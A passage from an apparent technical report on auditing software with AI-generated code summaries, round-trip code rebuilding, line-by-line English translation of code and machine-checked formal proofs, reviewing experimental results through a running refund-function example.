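The neutral summaries are the closest to what an auditor would read, because the summariser wasn't told that anything was wrong. The second step produced correct code from these summaries for more than a third of the faulty functions. In some of these cases the summary may have pointed out the bug. In others it must have misstated the faulty behaviour as correct or omitted the faulty detail, leaving the second step to fill it in. Either would mislead an auditor, but the experiment doesn't show how many cases were of each kind. The second step also received the function's name, and the functions come from a well-known benchmark, so a model could sometimes have produced the right code with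 little help from the summary.

Telling the summariser that the code had a bug raised the repair rate by almost 20 percentage points over a neutral summary. This suggests that the models could often detect the bug but didn't look for it, or didn't report it, when asked only to summarise. An auditor could tell the summariser that every function in a system has a bug, but this would be false for most of them. Twist and Zhang tested only faulty functions, so their results don't show how often the summariser would then report nonexistent bugs in correct code. The more accurate warning, that the code might have bugs, was much less effective.

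The results were very different when the models had to repair their own mistakes. Twist and Zhang had each model attempt 500 programming tasks and then summarise and rewrite the solutions that failed. Even with the most effective kind of summary, the models repaired only 5.2% of them on average, compared with 4.6% for direct repair and about 2% with neutral summaries. The models had probably misunderstood the tasks, so their summaries repeated the misunderstanding.

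If a model misreads the 30-day rule in this way, its summary may plainly include the wrong version, because the model has not detected an error. This helps an auditor, since someone who knows the shop's promise could then catch the mistake if the summary is detailed enough.

### Larger programs, shorter summaries and more layers

The 85.3% for GPT-5.2 comes from favourable conditions, because Khatib and colleagues did not test it on their programs with several classes or threads, where GPT-4 had done much worse than on single functions. They expect GPT-5.2 to do worse there too, though not as badly as GPT-4.

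The model's explanations also had no length limit, and an explanation of a short program can cover nearly every line. A file summary in a hierarchical system is usually much shorter than the code it describes, so it has less room for the detail that a mutation changes.

Finally, every description in the mutation test came directly from the code, whereas in a hierarchical summary only the lowest level does. Erata and colleagues give some idea of how much information a further step can lose. They studied a private business system of about 480,000 lines, whose specifications agreed with the code on 85.7% of 23,526 questions. After one more step of abstraction, agreement fell by about half, to 42.6%, mainly because the later document left out behaviour that the earlier one had described.

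## Rebuilding the code from its summary

The mutation test by Khatib and colleagues shows whether a description reveals one known change. A round trip tests much more of the description at once. One model describes a piece of code in prose. Another model, or the same one in a new session, writes new code from that description, and a program runs the original tests on the new code. The share of tests it passes is the description's fidelity. If a description of `refund_due` omits how the function counts the days, the rebuilt function may count them differently, and a test for day 30 would expose the difference.

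### Describing code and writing it again

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, introduced the round trip as a way to evaluate code models without paying people to write test questions. A model describes a few lines of a program in at most 128 characters. The team then deletes those lines, puts the description in their place and asks the model to fill the gap. The score for a piece of code x is

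RTC(x) = (1 / mn) Σ sim(x̂, x)

where the sum runs over m descriptions of x and n attempts, x̂, to rebuild the code from each. The term sim(x̂, x) is 1 if the rebuilt code passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. The team mostly used three descriptions and one attempt at each.

One of their examples is a function that skips items it has seen recently. When its list of recent items is full, a few lines reduce the count for the oldest item. An early version of Gemini Pro described those lines three times. One description omitted the condition that the list must be full, one was accurate enough, and one was wrong. Only the second led to code that passed, so the score was 1/3. The team often saw descriptions that left out an important part of the logic.

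A model can also succeed without the description when the surrounding code makes the answer obvious. To account for this, Allamanis and colleagues replaced the description with "TODO: Implement." and subtracted the resulting score from the score with the description. They call the difference the forward lift. On a set of short, self-contained functions, the same Gemini model scored 34.8% with its descriptions and 15.2% without them, a lift of 19.6 percentage points. More than two fifths of its successes may therefore not have depended on the descriptions.

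Weak tests are another problem. The team sampled code from open-source projects and discarded any fragment that could be deleted without changing a test result. This removed about 40% of the fragments, even though the tests ran all of them. A description could omit such code without lowering its fidelity score. The score covers only behaviour that the tests check, so it misses many of the defects an auditor wants to find, which are in behaviour that nobody tested.

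In *SONAR*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) ran 500 Python functions and versions rebuilt from their summaries on many automatically generated inputs, and measured how often the outputs matched. Summaries by Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.88 on average, and those by Phi-3.5 Mini, a much smaller model, scored 0.82. When two people agreed on which of two summaries was more accurate, that summary also had the higher score in 96% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8, which rated the summaries by reading them beside the code, rated the same summary higher in only 60%.

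An average score over inputs can hide a disagreement on the one input that matters. Suppose the generator tries returns on each day from 0 to 59, and the rebuilt `refund_due` has `<=` where the original has `<`. The two versions agree on 59 of the 60 days and score 0.98, even though the summary omits the defect.

### Eleven files from SymPy

In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog applied the round trip to whole files. They took eleven tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each with one file from SymPy, the symbolic mathematics program, and its tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a mid-sized model, described each file without seeing the tests. The same model then wrote the file again from the description. It also had the surrounding package with the file missing, and a list of the public names that the file had to define. These are averages over three runs:

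| File | Lines | Density | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| `contains` | 48 | 1.57 | 1.00 |
| `unitsystem_v2` | 205 | 1.30 | 0.61 |
| `unitsystem` | 205 | 1.22 | 0.63 |
| `homomorphisms` | 549 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| `point` | 1,376 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| `pycode` | 642 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| `symbol` | 925 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| `ast` | 1,869 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| `gamma_matrices` | 716 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| `lambdify` | 1,402 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
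| `rings` | 2,470 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Mean | 946 | 0.69 | 0.32 |

Only the shortest file was rebuilt perfectly every time. Its description was more than 1.5 times as long as the code and included details such as the exact wording of an error message. Across the eleven files, the correlation between density and fidelity was 0.88, and the four files with zero fidelity all had densities below 0.45.

The figures in the table suggest that file length does not fully explain why files with denser descriptions were rebuilt more faithfully. Longer files tended to have less dense descriptions and may be harder to rebuild, but length has a correlation of only about −0.54 with fidelity, and controlling for it leaves the correlation between density and fidelity at about 0.86. For example, `point` did fairly well despite its 1,376 lines, while `pycode`, less than half as long, scored zero. However, eleven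 files are very few for this analysis, and two of them appear to be versions of the same module.

Arman and Molybog found that the descriptions repeatedly omitted the same kinds of detail. Some left out an exact piece of text that the program should print, and others left out an import, the line that makes code from another file available. Others left out an invariant, a rule that must always hold, such as that an object never changes after it is created.

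The larger files often failed simply because the rebuilt file contained a syntax error or tried to import something that didn't exist. Other parts of SymPy load these files before any test can run, so a single such error made every test fail. This was the main cause of the zeros. A person might therefore still have learned a good deal about a file from a description with a fidelity of zero.

Documentation written for browsing did worse. Arman and Molybog tried OpenWiki, a tool that documents repositories for coding agents, on three files from an earlier version of their benchmark. Code rebuilt from OpenWiki's documentation had fidelities of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.67, compared with 0.73, 0.85 and 1.00 for code rebuilt from Arman and Molybog's descriptions. The documentation explained each file's public functions clearly but left out internal details needed to pass the tests, including a private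 helper function. File summaries in a typical hierarchical system leave out the same sort of detail.

### Better instructions

Arman and Molybog next had Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly rewrite the instructions for describing a file. They kept a new version only if it raised this score:

J = mean fidelity − 0.1 × (mean length in words / 300)

The final instructions require every import, the exact value of every constant, and the conditions for every result and error, which are the details that earlier descriptions had lost. Fidelity reached 1.0 on the three files used to develop the instructions. On two other files, it rose from 0.5 to 1.0 while the descriptions became shorter. Choosing the right details can evidently improve fidelity more than adding words, although five files are too few to show how widely this holds.

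The paper does not give the density of these descriptions, but it says that a faithful description of a single file is "comparable in size to the file itself", which would be a density of about 1. An auditor would save little time by reading such a description instead of the code, unless they found prose much easier to read.

The new descriptions were also good enough to replace the code in a more practical task. An agent had to write a corrected version of each of the eleven files without seeing the original:

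| What the agent received | Mean share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| Bug report only | 0.08 |
| Bug report and ordinary description | 0.21 |
| Bug report and description from the improved instructions | 0.71 |

Three of the four files that had scored zero in the round trip now scored between 0.95 and 1.00. Prose could therefore convey most of their tested behaviour, but the original descriptions had not. The score of 0.08 without a description is also a check on memorisation, because it shows that the model could rarely reproduce enough of a file unaided to pass its tests.

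When agents could read the code, the descriptions stopped helping. In the largest comparison, an agent fixed 33 of 58 bugs with the bug report alone and 29 when it also had an 80-word description of the file. That difference could be due to chance, but no kind of description led to more than one additional fix in any of the paper's comparisons. On 15 tasks from Django, full-length descriptions reduced fixes from 9 to 4, apparently because they led the agent to rewrite files that needed only a small edit. These results fit the theory that a summary made from the code adds no information for a reader who already has the code. They provide little evidence about audits, where the reader still has to choose which files to open.

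Descriptions did help when they contained information missing from the code. Arman and Molybog wrote a small access-control program that applied its rules in the order it received them. The intended policy was to apply them in order of priority, with a refusal overriding a permission of equal priority. An agent that had to add a function following this policy succeeded in all four attempts when the description included the policy. It failed in all four with OpenWiki's documentation, which accurately described the program as ignoring priority.

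An auditor would want OpenWiki's account, because it would expose the defect to anyone who knew the policy. The description that helped the agent would hide the defect, because it gave the policy as though the program followed it.

### Comparison with search summaries

The summaries that work well for finding reported bugs are much thinner than the descriptions that allowed a successful rebuild. These densities follow from the sizes given by Tawosi and colleagues for Meta-RAG and by Caumartin and colleagues for their role and technical summaries:

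| Descriptions | Purpose | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Role summaries | Search | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Meta-RAG, SymPy only | Search | 0.11 |
| Meta-RAG, average of 12 projects | Search | 0.20 |
| Technical summaries | Search | 0.30 to 0.60 |
| Four SymPy files with zero fidelity | Rebuilding | 0.22 to 0.43 |
| Five SymPy files with fidelity of 0.33 or more | Rebuilding | 0.56 to 1.57 |

The closest comparison is SymPy, where Meta-RAG's summaries are half as dense as the thinnest description in the round trip. Using that description, the model could not rebuild a file that passed any tests. This suggests that a summary can help a searcher find the right file even if it leaves out most of what the file does. The technical summaries also support this idea, since some were as dense as the description of `point`, but the extra detail did not consistently help the search.

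Dristi and Dwyer found a similar split. How well a summary preserved a function's behaviour had a correlation of 0.41 with success at writing tests from the summary. It had no significant correlation with how well the summary worked as a search query for the same function in Java. Summaries with less implementation detail worked better for search and worse for writing tests.

Still, the comparison of densities is rough. All eleven rebuilt files come from one project, their length and density are hard to separate, and a single import error could reduce a score to zero. Different models wrote the search summaries, with instructions that did not mention rebuilding. The comparison therefore does not establish 0.45, or any other density, as the threshold at which a description becomes adequate for an audit.

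The density needed also depends on what else the rebuilder can see. In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) used 72 changes that developers at a large company had made by conversing with an AI agent. A model turned each change and its conversation into a specification. The specifications were on average 5.7 times shorter than the changes, a density of about 0.18. Another agent rebuilt each change from its specification and scored 5.06 out of 6 on average. Unlike Arman and Molybog's rebuilder, this agent could search the whole repository for names, conventions and existing functions, so the specification didn't have to include them.

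That score is somewhat generous, because half of the points came from tests, and in 58% of cases the code passed those tests even before the change. Only 54.4% of the rebuilt changes passed all three of the study's checks. The developers' own review summaries, which were about a third as long as the specifications, scored 4.23. Specifications of the same length scored 4.81, so the choice of details again mattered as well as the length.

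### What changes in a rebuilt function

Hamidi, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Round-Trip Mutation Testing*, used the round trip to create faulty code deliberately. They started with 40 functions from five Python projects, each containing a real bug. GPT-4o-mini described each function in a few sentences and wrote a new version from the description, producing ten versions per function. The broad descriptions covered only the function's purpose, while the precise ones covered its steps and specific behaviour. The team then ran the tests on the original and rebuilt functions and compared the results and the values that the tests checked.

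| Rebuilt function | Broad description | Precise description |
|---|---|---|
| Was not valid Python | 0.25% | 0% |
| Crashed when run | 28.74% | 32.75% |
| Ran but behaved differently | 70.75% | 65.50% |
| Showed no difference in the tests | 0.25% | 2.00% |

Of the 400 functions that GPT-4o-mini rebuilt from broad descriptions, about 283 ran without any obvious sign of error but behaved differently from the original, and only one showed no difference. Precise descriptions did little better. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and it wrote each function without seeing the rest of the project, which probably explains many of the crashes. A current model with access to the repository would do better.

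In one example, a function turns a line of text into a comment and adds a space at the front unless the text starts with a space or one of five other characters, such as `!` or `#`. The description mentioned punctuation but didn't list the characters. GPT-4o-mini used `-`, `=` and `*`, so the new function looks reasonable but omits the space in different cases from the original.

Paltenghi and Chandra give the example of a business program that deletes the records of departing customers. The developer's review summary was accurate, but it omitted that the program should skip a customer only when both of two lists were empty. The rebuilt program stopped when either list was empty, so it could leave records undeleted. A reviewer could not have told from the summary which condition the real program used.

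Rebuilding several times does not reliably expose such gaps, so agreement between attempts is weak evidence that a description is complete. Paltenghi and Chandra found that two failed attempts from the same specification produced code almost as similar as two successful ones (0.86 against 0.89, where 1 means identical). They conclude that a gap in the specification tends to lead separate attempts to the same wrong answer. The functions that Hamidi and colleagues rebuilt from broad descriptions also repeated each other, with only about 21% on average failing a distinct set of tests.

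### What a pass or a failure proves

A rebuilt program can fail because the description lost something or because the model made a mistake. Arman and Molybog tried two open-weight models as rebuilders, and both scored zero on every file because they invented imports. A pass is ambiguous too, because the model may have guessed what the description left out. For any one detail of a program's behaviour, the chance that the rebuilt code gets it right is

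f = sa + (1 − s)g

where s is the chance that the description includes the detail, a is the chance that the model implements it correctly when it is there, and g is the chance that the model guesses it when it is missing.

Suppose a description includes half of the relevant details, and the model implements 95% of those correctly. If the missing details are standard behaviour that the model guesses 80% of the time, f is 0.875. If they are defects that it reproduces by chance 5% of the time, f is 0.5. The description retains the same share of details in both cases, but it scores much higher on ordinary code. Subtracting the score the model gets without a description, as Allamanis and colleagues did, removes only part of this effect, because a description of a function's purpose can make the standard behaviour easier to guess even when it omits the details.

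There is reason to expect g to be low for defects. *Assessing the Latent Automated Program Repair Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes that round trips remove bugs because models tend to write the most common version of a piece of code, which is usually correct. In Twist and Zhang's repair experiment, models often removed a bug by rebuilding the function from a neutral summary, which fits this explanation. If the tests check for correct behaviour, removing the bug raises the score.

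A round trip designed for auditors would start with defective code and check whether the same defect came back. Twist and Zhang counted how many bugs disappeared, but the functions that still failed may have contained new bugs instead of the old ones. Hamidi and colleagues also started from faulty functions, so some of the differences they recorded may have been repairs. They did not count the repairs or the bugs that survived.

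Differences between the original and rebuilt code can still help find bugs. Hamidi and colleagues simulated a developer who selects tests on which the two versions behave differently. With four tests, this method detected about 4.3 times as many real bugs as selecting tests with conventional mutations. With more tests, it levelled off at 44.6% of the bugs, while conventional mutations eventually reached 74.5%. An auditor could run both versions on the same inputs and investigate each disagreement, but would need to know the intended behaviour to decide which version was wrong.

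## Line-by-line descriptions and machine-checked properties

The descriptions that let a model rebuild a SymPy file reliably were about as long as the file itself. Prose of that length could still help people who cannot read code, or who know which sentences to check. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, tested a system meant for both. Verifiable literate programming (VLP) translates a Python program into English almost line by line, then asks the user about the lines that look doubtful. In this style, the refund function might become:

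```text
There is a refund_due function, whose inputs are order and return_date
  days = the number of days from order.delivery_date to return_date
  If days < 30, return order.price_paid
  Return 0
```

The English keeps the `<` sign because fixed rules copy conditions into it. A programmer would save almost no time by reading the English instead of the Python, but a shop manager who has never programmed could follow it and might notice that day 30 is missing.

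### What the translation still hides

Yuan and colleagues had two models write programs for 148 difficult tasks, each with about five tests, and collected the bugs that caused the failures. They translated every program into English. Two experienced programmers then decided whether a reader who didn't know Python's syntax or libraries could recognise each bug from the translation.

| Model that wrote the code | Bugs | Visible in the translation |
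|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 191 | 156 (82%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 203 | 169 (83%) |

The two programmers could recognise between 86% and 91% of the visible bugs from the faulty line and a few lines around it. This is encouraging, since condensed summaries often lose this kind of detail. However, the programmers also had the code, the tests and the error messages, so they knew what had gone wrong before they looked for the bug. An auditor without that help would probably notice fewer.

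Most of the hidden bugs, 35 from one model and 34 from the other, involved calls to libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. The translation records which library function the program calls, what it passes in and where the result goes. Judging whether the call is correct requires knowledge of the library. The program may call the wrong function, use an argument incorrectly or mishandle the result. It may also fail to account for a side effect, such as a call that changes the original list as well as returning a new one.

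The refund function could contain a bug of this kind. If the shop recorded times as well as dates, Python's `days` would count only complete 24-hour periods, which isn't clear from the description "the number of days". A coat delivered at 6 p.m. on 1 May and returned at 9 a.m. on 31 May would count as 29 days, so the customer would get a refund, but a customer who returned the same coat that evening would not.

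The largest group of visible bugs (44% to 47%) came from requests that didn't fully specify the behavior. The model filled the gap with a plausible choice that failed the tests. For example, it might filter out records that the user expected to keep, or return a substitute value where the user wanted an error message. The translation shows these choices, but only the user can judge whether they are wrong.

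### From a request to a list of questions

VLP therefore puts these choices to the user. It works in four steps:

1. **Translation.** A program breaks the Python code into its grammatical parts and turns each part into English by a fixed rule. Where the result would be unreadable, mostly at library calls, a language model writes a short phrase such as "create a dataframe". The rules still fix the inputs, the result and the order of events.
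2. **Linking.** A model splits the user's request into single requirements. For each one, the system finds the three passages of the translation closest in meaning, and a model decides which of them really correspond to it.
3. **Questions.** A model compares each requirement with its linked passages. It also examines whatever has no link, because a requirement without a passage may be a missing step and a passage without a requirement may be an unwanted extra. The user sees each doubtful line in context, with a question, and can accept a suggested change, keep the line or write a comment. The system then corrects the code and the translation.
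4. **Checking.** The translation also contains assertions, which are statements that must be true at a given point in the program. Once the user has approved them, a tool called CrossHair searches for inputs that break them. This is bounded model checking: it covers every possible run of the program up to a set limit, and returns a failing input if it finds one.

Suppose the shop's owner had asked for "refunds under our 30-day returns policy". VLP might have displayed the line containing `days < 30`, with a question about whether a return on day 30 should get a refund. If the owner had said yes, the system would have changed `<` to `<=`. If the owner had also approved an assertion that returns up to and including day 30 get a full refund, CrossHair could have tested the old code and produced a return on day 30 as a counterexample.

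The fixed rules make most of the translation dependable, but a model selects which lines to ask the user about. A user who answers only those questions won't see a bug in a line the model didn't flag. A model also writes the phrases that describe library calls, and Yuan and colleagues did not measure how often they were wrong. Another model, rather than a proof, checks whether the program uses its libraries correctly, and most of the hidden bugs were in library use.

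### Results with simulated and real users

The main experiment used 1,140 general programming tasks and 30 tasks that required a model to turn a finance paper into working code. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each attempted both sets. The share of programs that passed all their tests ranged from 28.7% to 73.2% without VLP and from 65.4% to 93.5% with it, depending on the model and the set. Three earlier methods that consult the user through questions before coding, editable comments or proposed tests did worse than VLP overall.

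These gains were measured with simulated users. A language model answered the questions with access to the reference solution, which gave it a more complete account of what the program should do than real users usually have. Yuan and colleagues asked three people to grade simulated and real answers without knowing which was which. For correctness, agreement between simulated and real answers was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement, and agreement between real users was 0.72.

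The study with real people had eight participants, four professional programmers and four people with little programming experience. They worked on eight tasks that the model's first attempt had failed. Each person used each of the four methods on two tasks, so there were only 16 attempts with VLP. Its pass rate was between the two models' results with simulated users, although the participants all worked with GPT-5.4, the stronger model. Participants rated VLP highest for finding problems and understanding the code. It slowed them down on short tasks but compared better on long ones.

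Choosing the right lines to ask about mattered a lot. On a harder subset of the general tasks, GPT-5.4 passed 91.9% with the full system and 72.3% when the team removed the links between request and translation. Some failures remained because no line looked doubtful. For example, one request was to delete certain files and record them in a log, but the tests required a particular Python logging tool that wasn't in the request, and nothing in the request or the program could have prompted a question about it.

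### How many questions a repository would raise

The number of questions varied widely with the model and the type of task:

| Tasks | Model | Questions per task | Questions per line of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| General programming | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.87 | 0.098 |
| General programming | GPT-5.4 | 8.79 | 0.223 |
| Finance papers | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 11.63 | 0.053 |
| Finance papers | GPT-5.4 | 86.07 | 0.264 |

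Yuan and colleagues did not try VLP on a large repository, so the following figures are extrapolated. At 0.053 to 0.264 questions per line, the 1.1 million lines of DNext would produce roughly 58,000 to 290,000 questions. At one minute each, answering them would take about 970 to 4,840 hours, compared with 5,500 hours for reading all the code.

The real number could be much lower. The programs in the experiment were new and often wrong, and between 55% and 66% of the questions led to a change in the code. A system that has run for years should contain fewer mismatches per line. But VLP needs a request to compare with the code, and the requests behind an old system may be scattered over thousands of tickets and conversations, or lost. One minute is also optimistic for a question like how a telecommunications company bills a cancelled order.

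VLP seems better suited to reviewing each change as an agent writes it, when the request is available and the user remembers what they meant. Even then, someone has to answer 86 questions about a finance program of perhaps 330 lines.

### Proving a property instead of describing the code

The number of lines to describe grows with the code, but a requirement can stay the same length however much code it covers. The shop's promise fits on one line:

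0 ≤ d − delivery(o) ≤ 30 ⟹ refund_due(o, d) = price_paid(o), for every order o and return date d

This is a formal property, a precise statement that a program either satisfies or doesn't. (The arrow means "implies".) Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program satisfies such a property on every input. Nobody could prove this property for the defective `refund_due`, because the function returns 0 on day 30. An auditor would not have to find the function or rely on a summariser to mention the sign.

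A language model can write a proof that code is correct, and a proof checker, which is a fairly small program, tests every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this is one of the best uses for language models because it doesn't matter if they write nonsense. The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model tries again. Kleppmann would rather have AI prove that its code is correct than have people review the code.

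A property leaves out even more of the code than a summary does. The line above omits how the shop takes payments, calculates tax and sends refunds. But once a property is proved, what it states is true of the code, provided that the proof's assumptions about the language and the machine are right.

A 200-word summary can't include the sign in each of 11,000 comparisons. But a single proved property can rule out every wrong sign that would break the refund promise, anywhere in the code, because the prover has worked through the details. A failed proof is less informative, because either the code is wrong or the model failed to find the proof.

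Some useful properties are short enough for anyone to read. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof of one such property for a blockchain, that any transaction the network accepts can pay at least its fees when it runs. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, when AI agents were much less help. It was about a simplified model of the system, so it did not show whether the code matched the model.

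### The proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, proofs about real code took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests. A fuzz test feeds a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to find any that crash it. The verification project turned existing fuzz tests into properties, so Claude had to prove that no input could cause a crash.

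The exact conditions matter, because, as Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out, people mean many different things by "formally verified". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets them out:

| Part of the claim | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|
| Code | 239 fuzz-test entry points, meaning the places where a test passes data into a library |
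| Inputs | Any input under 64 MB |
| Result | The program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion |
| Machine | Single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, with a fixed amount of memory |
| Operating system | A mathematical model of how Linux behaves |

Because the proofs are about the compiled program, they don't depend on the compiler, the software that turns source code into processor instructions. RISC-V processors are much less common than x86 ones, but the method is unlikely to stay limited to them. A week later, Leip (2026) announced a proof covering the complete run of an x86 program on Linux in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*.

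*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports about 180 million lines of proofs for the libraries. Nobody has to read them, because the proof checker verifies them. The work took a few weeks and also revealed defects. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow (writing past the end of a block of memory) in the XML library libexpat. Claude fixed bugs as it went, so some of the proofs apply to corrected code. It could not find proofs for some programs.

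Given these results, an auditor could stop looking for crashes at the 239 entry points under the stated conditions. The results would not help with the refund defect, since a function can return zero on day 30 without crashing. The project could reuse existing tests because almost any program should avoid crashing. No ready-made test contains the shop's returns policy, so someone has to write that property down.

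Properties specific to one program can be proved at scale too. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, follows its published standard. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) goes further, reporting that Google DeepMind's agents proved properties of the unmodified compiled code of Signal, the encrypted messaging service, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read older messages.

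Those proofs contain about 6.5 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs. They rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which state the properties and describe the processor mathematically. Reading those lines at 200 an hour would take 130 hours, and formal definitions are probably slower to read than ordinary code. The processor description should be reusable for other programs, though, so an auditor might have less to read on a second project.

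### Does the property match the requirement?

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove is increasingly the difficult part. One shortcut is to generate the properties from the code. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that does this when a model translates a program from one language to another. The tool derives from the original program a property that any correct translation must satisfy. This works well for translation, but it would preserve existing defects. For example, a property derived from `refund_due` would require the new version to keep refusing refunds on day 30.

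A property written from a requirement can also fail to capture it. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, give the example of a program that should sort a list. If the property requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. They also cite a benchmark whose makers reviewed its formal properties by hand and found that about a tenth were too weak and another sixth were badly translated from the task.

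Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs, each with a plain-English requirement and a formal version of it. Some pairs had a deliberate error in either the requirement or the formal version. In 1,029 others, the formal version was reworded without changing its meaning, so that a tool could not score well just by noticing edits. The pairs covered four formal languages. In Dafny, the only one where the pairs came from programs rather than mathematics problems, all 182 faulty pairs still passed machine-checked verification.

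Their tool, claimcheck, uses two models. Claude Haiku 4.5 translates the formal property into English without seeing the requirement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compares that translation with the requirement, without seeing the formal version. One requirement was to remove the front element of a list, but the property described removing the last element instead. Haiku translated it as returning "all elements except the last one", and Sonnet reported the conflict.

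The score in this table is the average of the percentage of sound pairs that the method accepts and the percentage of faulty pairs that it rejects. Guessing would score 50.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model compares requirement and property directly | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewordings and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
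| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Claimcheck's rejection rate for faulty pairs fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points when Amster and colleagues let the translating model see the requirement. A model that has been shown what a text is supposed to say tends to read that meaning into it, much as GPT-4 described a broken `get_min` as returning the minimum. Code summaries might also improve if one model described the code without seeing the shop's terms and another compared the description with those terms.

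On Lean, claimcheck rejected 88.4% of the faulty pairs, while the single model with the list rejected 95.9%. Claimcheck still scored higher overall because it wrongly rejected about 13% of the sound pairs, compared with about 30% for the single model. An auditor who most fears missing an error might prefer the single model despite its extra false alarms.

On Dafny, claimcheck rejected 94.5% of the faulty pairs and 8.3% of the sound ones. Suppose a system has 1,000 formal properties and the same proportion are faulty as in the hand-checked benchmark, about 267. At those rates, claimcheck would flag 252 of the faulty properties and 61 of the sound ones, and miss 15. Reading the 313 flagged properties would be manageable because they are short, and about four out of five would be faulty.

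Real errors may be harder to spot than the planted ones. Most of the faulty pairs in Isabelle and Rocq stated the opposite of the requirement, and every property was short enough to take in at once. The two-step method may also become unnecessary as models improve. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, a single comparison scored between 91.4 and 94.8. A version of claimcheck that also showed the judge the formal property scored at most one point higher than the single comparison with the list. In an earlier experiment that Amster and colleagues cite, translating Lean statements back into English did worse than direct comparison.

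None of these methods can check a property that nobody wrote. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib. The post reports 105 million runs with no memory errors in the verified code (quoted in jmason.ie, 2026), but the fuzzing still found two bugs. One was a buffer overflow in the runtime, the supporting software that the proofs assumed was correct. The other let an attacker stop the program from working, which no proof had ruled out because the specification had no property about it.

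## Experiments with human reviewers

A person still has to decide whether a formal property matches what the shop promised, or whether the program that a summary describes does what it should. The most useful experiment on how well people do this would be to plant defects in an unfamiliar codebase, give some reviewers layered summaries and the code and others only the code, and count the defects each group finds in the same time. A literature search found no such experiment, so the evidence from human reviewers is indirect.

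Some existing work has a similar design. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a layered review process for AI-written changes to several files, which Gullstrand Heander and colleagues developed with 17 practitioners. A follow-up survey of 43 people helped evaluate it, but opinions about a process don't show how many defects it finds. Yuan and colleagues measured whether people ended up with working programs, but their eight participants read English almost as long as the code.

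### Judging hidden code from a description

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) is the closest match to an audit by prose alone. Virk and Liu recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science. A model wrote and ran code to answer eight business questions about a fictional television company, such as why sales suddenly peaked on certain dates, then explained its methods and results in prose. The participants saw only the explanation and had to list its shortcomings.

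Participants worked under better conditions than most auditors could expect. Virk and Liu checked each explanation by hand and corrected any that were inaccurate or incomplete. A highlighted note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before criticising it, and the three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

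Even so, the participants didn't find any flaw consistently, and all ten missed some serious ones. One question asked how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI had tested only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed. Most didn't object that the explanation of the sales peaks ignored holidays, although anyone in marketing knows that holidays affect sales. A lack of technical knowledge can't fully explain what the participants missed, because 72.2% of the 79 flaws they identified involved technical content.

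Participants more often noticed a step that was wrong than a step that was missing. When the task was to add variables that might help predict sales, nobody named one that the AI should have included. This is discouraging for audits, because a defect is often something the code fails to do, such as checking access before displaying an order. An accurate summary describes only the steps in the code, so the reader has to work out what is missing.

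Virk and Liu then tried to make the explanations easier to criticise. Eighteen new participants read versions divided into clear steps, and for half of the tasks each step also came with two alternatives the AI could have chosen. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed that the AI had tested a single price, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives. Yet on four of the eight tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws by a large margin, even though the alternatives had little to do with those flaws. Seeing alternatives may have made people think harder in general, but groups of nine are too small to be sure.

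The participants were not professional auditors, who should do better. On the other hand, the study left out mistakes that are visible only in the code, such as a call to a library function that doesn't exist, so every flaw the participants missed was one that a reader could in principle have recognised from the prose. Similarly, a shop manager may read that `refund_due` pays "if fewer than 30 days have passed" and know the shop's refund promise, but still not connect the two.

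### Explanations next to the code

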